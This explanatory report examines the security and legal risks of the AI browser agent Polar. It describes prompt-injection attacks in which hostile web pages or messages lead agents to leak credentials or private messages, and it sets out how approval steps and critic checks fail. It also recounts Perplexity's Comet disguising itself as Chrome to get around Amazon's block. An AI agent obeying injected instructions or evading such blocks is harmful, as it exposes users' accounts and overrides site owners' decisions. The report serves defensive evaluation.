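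Prompt injection is possible because a model receives everything in one stream of text. When an agent writes a daily email summary, that stream contains the harness's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the inbox. The harness can label each part, but the labels are text too, and the model has only learned how much weight to give them. Training can therefore make the model less likely to obey instructions in an email, but can't rule it out. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

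### One agent with access to every account

An injection can make a chatbot with no access to the user's accounts give a wrong answer. Polar's agent works in the user's logged-in sessions, so an injection could also let an attacker use the user's email or customer database.

Browsers normally keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which stops a script on a recipe site from reading the email open in the next tab. An agent can read both because the user has allowed it to work on every site. If text on the recipe site can direct the agent to the inbox, the attacker gets around the policy without breaking it, and the browser can't distinguish that visit from one the user wanted.

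Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven AI browsers, including Atlas and Chrome with Gemini, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. Four of the seven created ways around the same-origin policy, and the team successfully attacked one. Co-author David Kohlbrenner advised people not to trust these agents in a browser that holds their credentials, according to Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*. People who followed that advice could not use most of what Polar sells.

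In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits described its attacks on several AI browsers, which it did not name. In one test, the firm sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page, it leaked contact names or pieces of other messages. The hostile text and the private data were on the same site, so even a same-origin policy for agents would not have kept them apart. Polar suggests tasks on LinkedIn and Reddit, which also display text written by strangers.

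In another test, the agent silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled. A user who didn't notice might then type confidential information into it.

### BioShocking and the Claude for Chrome flaw

The security firm LayerX got six AI browsing products to hand over login credentials by presenting the request as part of a game. Android Authority (2026) reported the research, called BioShocking, on 30 June. The products were Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. In each case, the user asked the agent to win the game, and the agent copied credentials from a GitHub repository that the user was logged in to. LayerX used a test file, so no real secrets leaked.

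LayerX notified the five browser makers in October 2025 and Anthropic in January 2026. It lists OpenAI's browser as fixed, Perplexity's case as "closed / ignored" and Anthropic's patch as failed. The other three companies did not respond. OpenAI has discontinued Atlas, the only product with a working fix.

LayerX did not test Polar or measure how often the attack works, and the user first had to open the hostile page and ask the agent to play. But the attack worked on agents from six companies, so the weakness was not one developer's oversight.

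Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had a different kind of flaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), another extension in the same browser could fake a click and start one of nine preset Claude tasks if it could run scripts on Claude's website. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. Anthropic had limited outsiders to the nine tasks after an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, let them send any instruction.

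By default, Claude still asked the user for approval before it read anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking" it went ahead silently. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it 7.7 out of 10 for severity in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking". Manifold reported it on 21 May 2026, and Anthropic had not patched it by 14 July, eight releases later. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and remove any extension they did not fully trust.

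A better model would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the extension, and Manifold reproduced it with three different Claude models. Only the approval step protected the user's email from the attacker, and users who wanted hands-off automation had switched it off. A company testing Polar should check whether other extensions can reach its agent, though this case is not evidence that Polar has a similar fault.

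### How often injected instructions succeed

Anthropic's September system card has some of the most detailed figures for browser agents. The company built 110 test environments, each with a hostile instruction that the agent was certain to encounter, and made ten attempts in each. A program checked whether the agent had followed the instruction. Anthropic ran the test without safeguards and then with "auto mode", which scans incoming content for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions.

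| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

These are very good results, but with no successes in 1,100 attempts, a true rate of up to about 0.27% would still be plausible if the attempts were independent. However, ten attempts in the same environment have a lot in common. If each environment counts as a single trial, up to about 2.7% of similar environments could be vulnerable.

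The attacks were also somewhat out of date, because Anthropic developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones. The company warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. In a coding test, an automated attacker trained on the same scenarios succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, even with incoming content being scanned. It broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts, though real attackers rarely get that many attempts at a target they have practised on. When a trained attacker targeted agents that operate a computer's screen, which is closer to Polar's work, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

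An agent's resistance to hostile instructions depends heavily on its model. The security company Gray Swan tested models on 37 scenarios, and Anthropic published the comparison. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most of the other companies' models, the chance was between 24% and 53%. Polar has not disclosed which models it uses, so its agent could be anywhere in this range before any protection Polar adds.

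A product that uses several models may be only as safe as the weakest one that reads a hostile page. In Anthropic's browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened in sessions that had switched to an older Claude model. Polar could face the same problem if it gives simple steps to a cheaper model.

Even a low success rate adds up over many attacks. If each hostile encounter has a 1% chance of success and the encounters are independent, 100 of them give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). At 0.1%, the chance is almost 10%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats the 1% rate that Anthropic reported for its browser extension as a meaningful risk. The calculation counts only encounters with hostile text. Most pages contain none, and how often an office worker's agent encounters it is unknown.

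Real encounters are also not fully independent. If each attempt had an independent 2.64% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 23% of Anthropic's environments, but the actual figure for Fable 5.1 was 9%. The successes were concentrated in ten environments, where 29 of 100 attempts worked. A scheduled workflow could therefore read one hostile page every day for a year without harm, but if it kept returning to a page where attacks work 29% of the time, there would be an 82% chance of at least one successful attack within five runs.

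Attacks that use hostile instructions are succeeding less often. In February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in Polar's benchmark chart, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a screen-based test without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Defences and how they fail

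Google trains its Gemini model on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting, which directs the model to put the user's instructions ahead of anything on the page. Training protects the agent on every site without interrupting the user, but an attacker can look for an attack the training did not cover.

Filters scan a page or email before the model acts on it. They work badly on office email, which is full of legitimate instructions. "Please send me the March invoice" is harmless from the company's accountant but may be an attack from a stranger, so a filter would need to check who sent the message and what the user wants as well as the wording.

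A second model can check each action before the browser carries it out. Google calls its version the User Alignment Critic. Microsoft Edge has a similar check that pauses and asks the user whether to continue if a website seems unrelated to the task. These checks work best for narrow tasks. Research on competitors can reasonably lead to almost any website, and in a batch of 20 outreach emails, one more to an attacker's address would look ordinary.

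A browser can also limit where the agent goes. Chrome gives its agent one set of sites it may read and another where it may act, according to Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025). These limits make it harder to move data from an inbox to an attacker's website. They would not have prevented the Instagram leak if the agent was allowed to read and write messages there.

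Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule. An agent may load any site first, but after that it may contact only that site. If its context contains material from two or more sites, it may not contact any. This prevents the agent from sending one site's data to another, but it would also prevent Polar's competitor readout from opening a second rival's website.

Polar's parallel agents might avoid this if each were confined to one site and returned only a narrow fact, such as a price. But if the agents can write free text to their shared memory, one could pass a hostile instruction to all the others.

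Approval steps leave the decision to the user, whom the hostile text can't command. LayerX argues that its attack would have failed if the agent had asked for approval once before copying data from GitHub. But people get used to clicking "yes". Trail of Bits warns that users who have to review long documents may accept them blindly, and calls the result "security theater".

Watching the agent helps if it wanders off the task, but the user can't see text hidden in a page and may notice the problem too late. Opening a single link may be enough to leak private data, because the link's address can carry that data to whoever runs the site. Few people could watch ten agents at once, and even fewer could do so overnight.

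### Polar's guardrails

Polar tells users they can watch the agent, take over at any time and make sensitive decisions themselves. It also has guardrails "designed to prevent the agent from independently taking high-risk actions". The word "independently" suggests the agent asks for approval, but Polar's homepage does not describe an approval step or define a high-risk action.

The recurring outreach that Polar advertises can run unattended only if a LinkedIn message to a stranger doesn't count as high-risk. But in that case, the guardrails don't cover one of the easiest ways for a misled agent to embarrass its user.

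TechRepublic found in August that detailed documentation of the controls was limited, and the homepage had added little by late October. The homepage has no information on whether the guardrails also apply to scheduled runs, what happens if nobody answers a request for approval, or whether users can restrict the agent to certain sites. It also lists no specific defence against prompt injection.

There appears to be no published security test of Polar. The University of Washington team presented its study in April 2026, before Polar replaced Composer. Outsiders therefore have no measurement of how often hostile instructions in web pages succeed against Polar, and its SOC 2 report would not provide one.

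Companies can do some of this testing themselves. TechRepublic recommends that IT teams decide which messages, uploads, purchases, deletions and website visits need confirmation, and check that the logs record actions and approvals. It also recommends testing the agent with hostile instructions in web pages, messages, documents and application records. Testers can use a test account and plant an instruction to do something harmless and easy to spot, such as adding a word to a note.

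A handful of tests won't reveal much, because a true failure rate of 14% would still be plausible after 20 runs without a failure. Ruling out a 1% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Some runs should take place with nobody at the screen, to check that the agent waits for approval and doesn't go ahead after a delay. IT teams should also check how quickly Polar installs Chromium's security updates, because Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers were weeks or months behind.

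### What can run unattended

Approval steps conflict with Polar's promise of many hours of autonomous work. No one would approve each of the roughly 5,400 actions in a fifteen-hour task. If the agent asked only about actions that affect other people or are hard to undo, and these were 1% of the total, the user would have 54 to approve. That is manageable, but if the first request comes at midnight, the agent may sit idle until morning.

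The agent can avoid most of the waiting by doing the reversible work first and queuing everything else. In the morning, the user reviews one list showing each message's recipient and full text. The following division would suit many offices.

| Action | Run unattended? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read public pages in a browser with no logged-in accounts | Yes | An attack can distort the findings but can't reach private accounts |
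| Read an inbox or LinkedIn messages | Only if the agent can't send anything or open other sites | Strangers can place text there, next to private data |
| Write drafts or fill in a new spreadsheet | Yes, if nobody else sees them yet | The user can correct or delete the result |
| Send messages, share files or publish | No | Other people may act on a mistake before anyone notices |
| Delete or overwrite shared records | No, unless the software keeps old versions | Colleagues may rely on the wrong data |
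| Make payments or change passwords and permissions | No | One mistake can cost money or lock the user out |

The agent also needs limits on what it can read. In the BioShocking test, the damage began when the agent, misled by a hostile page, read a file in a private account. Either step alone would have done much less harm. A careful user would therefore run public research and inbox work as separate tasks with no shared memory.

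An agent that only drafts messages can still save most of the time that sending them automatically would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter spends ten minutes researching and writing to each of 20 candidates, or 200 minutes in all. If the agent prepares the drafts overnight and the recruiter spends a minute and a half checking each one, the work takes the recruiter 30 minutes. That saves 85% of the time, and the recruiter still sees every message before it goes out. Strawberry, one of Polar's competitors, gives similar advice, noting that an agent can draft a reply without having permission to send it.

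Drafts are less useful when the job depends on a quick exchange, such as agreeing on a date with a venue. A company could let the agent send a few fixed messages to known contacts and keep the rest as drafts. Drafts can also contain the attacker's material. Trail of Bits got an agent to recommend a company that did not exist, so the sources behind a supplier ranking need checking even if the agent never sends anything.

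The user can't enforce a rule that the agent may only draft messages just by writing it in the prompt, because the agent reads the prompt and the hostile text in the same stream. In a logged-in session, the website will accept the agent's click on "send" as the user's own, so either the browser has to block that click or the agent has to use an account that isn't allowed to send.

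## Whether websites permit an agent to act as the user

A user can give Polar access to an account, but the website's terms may forbid automated use, so Polar could break those terms even when it follows the user's instructions.

### LinkedIn's rules and Polar's own example

Polar's homepage suggests "recurring LinkedIn outreach" as a scheduled workflow, and a customer at Neural Earth praises the product's "LinkedIn execution". LinkedIn's user agreement has long prohibited bots and other unauthorised automated methods of sending messages or adding contacts. Its help pages also forbid browser extensions that automate activity on the site. The rules make no exception for automation that the account holder requested, so a user who runs such a workflow without LinkedIn's permission probably breaks the agreement.

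LinkedIn can restrict an account temporarily or close it permanently. A recruiter could lose ten years of contacts and conversations. If outreach carried a hypothetical 2% risk of this each month, the risk over a year would be about 22%. Polar would lose at most a subscriber. Its homepage doesn't warn users that a site may object.

LinkedIn has also gone to court over automation. In 2022, a federal court found that data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles, although an appeals court had sided with hiQ on the federal anti-hacking law. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the main legal dispute about browser agents, has also moved from hacking law toward contract law.

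### Amazon's case against Comet

The dispute predates Comet. In November 2024, Perplexity was buying products for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity then agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms.

Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in August 2025. According to Kaba, Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, Perplexity refused to identify the agent, and when Amazon blocked it, Perplexity got around the block within 24 hours by releasing a new version. In the letter, dated 31 October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity identify its agent and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do.

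A website that can identify an agent can also block it. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (the label a browser sends to a website to identify itself) that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. In its complaint, Amazon called Comet's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and, in a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), described Amazon's demand as a threat to all internet users. In court, Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers.

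The companies also disagreed about Amazon's motives. Perplexity argued that Amazon mainly feared shoppers would see fewer advertisements, according to FindLaw. Amazon denied this and said the assistant made shopping worse. For example, Kaba's letter said Comet did not let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way. That is a real drawback, but customers could weigh it for themselves. The letter's security argument is stronger because it cites published reports that attackers could mislead Comet through prompt injection and phishing.

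### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if the account holders had. She considered it a close question.

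The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused it before its start date of 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, were among several organisations that then filed briefs supporting Perplexity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and so has its own interest in what browsers may do for their users, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order, according to Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026).

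On 4 August, the three judges cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the court first asked who had accessed Amazon's. The law firm WSGR sets out the reasoning:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as what to click.
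3. The browser carries out the action. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The assistant can't be the one who does so, because the law applies to persons and the assistant is a tool.

Amazon had objected that Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant through customers' accounts. The judges held that the servers did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. They also noted that the CFAA is both a criminal and a civil law, so courts should resolve doubts about its meaning against liability. Amazon's reading could have made ordinary users criminals for letting an agent shop. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

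An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, had looked promising for Amazon. The same appeals court had held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges distinguished that case on the ground that Comet's users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon.

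The ruling does not establish a general right to use agents. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be "accessing" a site. The court also left open claims under other laws, and said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

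### Amazon turns to contract law

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, which still has to decide the case. The new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

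Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, though Amazon has not yet proved this. If the accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's site, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's.

A website can block an agent without winning a lawsuit, as Amazon did on 20 September with Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

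Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, treats the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 purchases, which Perplexity made through its own accounts, better than it fits Comet. An agent in a customer's own browser is more like an assistant who phones the restaurant for one diner, though if thousands of diners use the same assistant, the restaurant may reasonably want it to identify itself.

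### Reading an order history and messaging strangers

Perplexity's side argues that an agent is the user's tool and has the same permission as the user. EFF agrees, on both legal and technical grounds. Amazon argues that a site may set conditions, require agents to identify themselves and protect its other customers. Which view is more convincing depends on what the agent does.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to list last year's Amazon orders for a tax return. The agent opens pages that Amazon already shows this customer and reads nobody else's data. The main risk is that malicious text could trick the agent into revealing an address or buying something, and the shopper who chose to use the agent bears most of that risk. Amazon might have to handle a refund, which gives it some reason to want the agent identified. It could then let the agent read pages and ask for confirmation at checkout.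 A complete ban is harder to justify as protection for other customers. But Amazon evidently objects even to reading, since it also accuses Muse of scraping account data.

A recruiter might have an agent send a hundred LinkedIn messages to strangers. The tool argument is weak here even if we accept its premise, because an agent that inherits the user's permission also inherits its limits, and LinkedIn does not permit users to automate messages. The recipients matter too, because they never agreed to receive automated messages. Writing a hundred messages by hand at three minutes each takes five hours, which discourages most people from doing it daily, but an agent removes that restraint. If 10,000 users each sent a hundred messages a day, LinkedIn's members would receive a million more messages daily.

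The harm comes from the number of unwanted messages, not the agent itself. Someone who pastes the same text a hundred times by hand is just as annoying. A limit on messages to strangers would address the problem more directly than a ban on agents, and would still let people use an agent for their own records. Identification would help a site enforce different limits for different uses, but developers have little reason to identify their agents if the site will just block them.

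The August ruling does not distinguish between these two examples, because the user accesses the site in both. That protects the developer from one kind of claim but leaves the user exposed to others. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He warns that if courts strictly enforce every website's conditions, people could get into legal trouble for ordinary browsing because they didn't check each site's rules. But he also thinks sites need some power to refuse access to fend off attacks, even if they will claim more of it than they need.

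Developers may not be safe from other claims either. Goldman notes that in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. On Goldman's reading, the brokers operated the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. Software that sends thousands of sales messages is more like RMG's than an agent that reads one person's orders is.

### Polar's tasks with and without permission

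The lawsuit concerns Comet, but its reasoning would probably help Polar too if Polar's agent works the same way, browsing on the user's computer and sending screenshots to the company, as it appears to. WSGR advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. Polar could lose that protection if it moved scheduled tasks to its own servers so that they could run while a laptop was closed.

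Long, unattended tasks also differ more from what the court considered. A Comet user who asks for a product is usually waiting for the answer, whereas a Polar user may be asleep when a workflow saved months earlier runs and Polar's harness directs the task for hours. The user still gave the instruction, but a court might find that the developer has more control over such a task.

Some of Polar's advertised tasks depend much more than others on sites that may object:

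| Task | Likely objection | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring LinkedIn outreach | Automated messages break LinkedIn's rules | The agent drafts messages outside LinkedIn and the user sends them |
| Research on people's LinkedIn profiles | LinkedIn also restricts automated reading and copying | Data from a supplier with the right to provide it |
| Competitor readout | Some sites restrict automated reading even of public pages | Official data feeds, or sites that allow agents |
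| Daily email summary | Probably little, since users are reading their own mail | A connector to the mailbox |
| Rent rolls and customer records | Depends on the employer's contract with the software company | A connector, or a separate account with limited rights |

Sales and recruiting are the riskiest of Polar's markets because much of the work happens on LinkedIn, which a recruiter can't easily replace. Property records and internal databases look safer because the employer pays for the software and can ask the supplier to allow an agent, or switch suppliers at renewal.

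Official permission would make those tasks more dependable. With a connector, the site can identify which program is calling and cap its messages without closing the account. A workflow would also be less likely to stop suddenly because the site had started blocking it.

But needing permission would undermine Polar's promise to work on "any website on the internet". If Polar needed an agreement with each important site, the sites could charge for access, refuse tasks that compete with their own products, or admit only large partners. LinkedIn has a commercial reason to refuse because it sells its own tools to recruiters and sales staff. Polar, a small start-up, also has much less bargaining power than Meta, which could not keep Muse in Amazon's store even though the two companies do business together.
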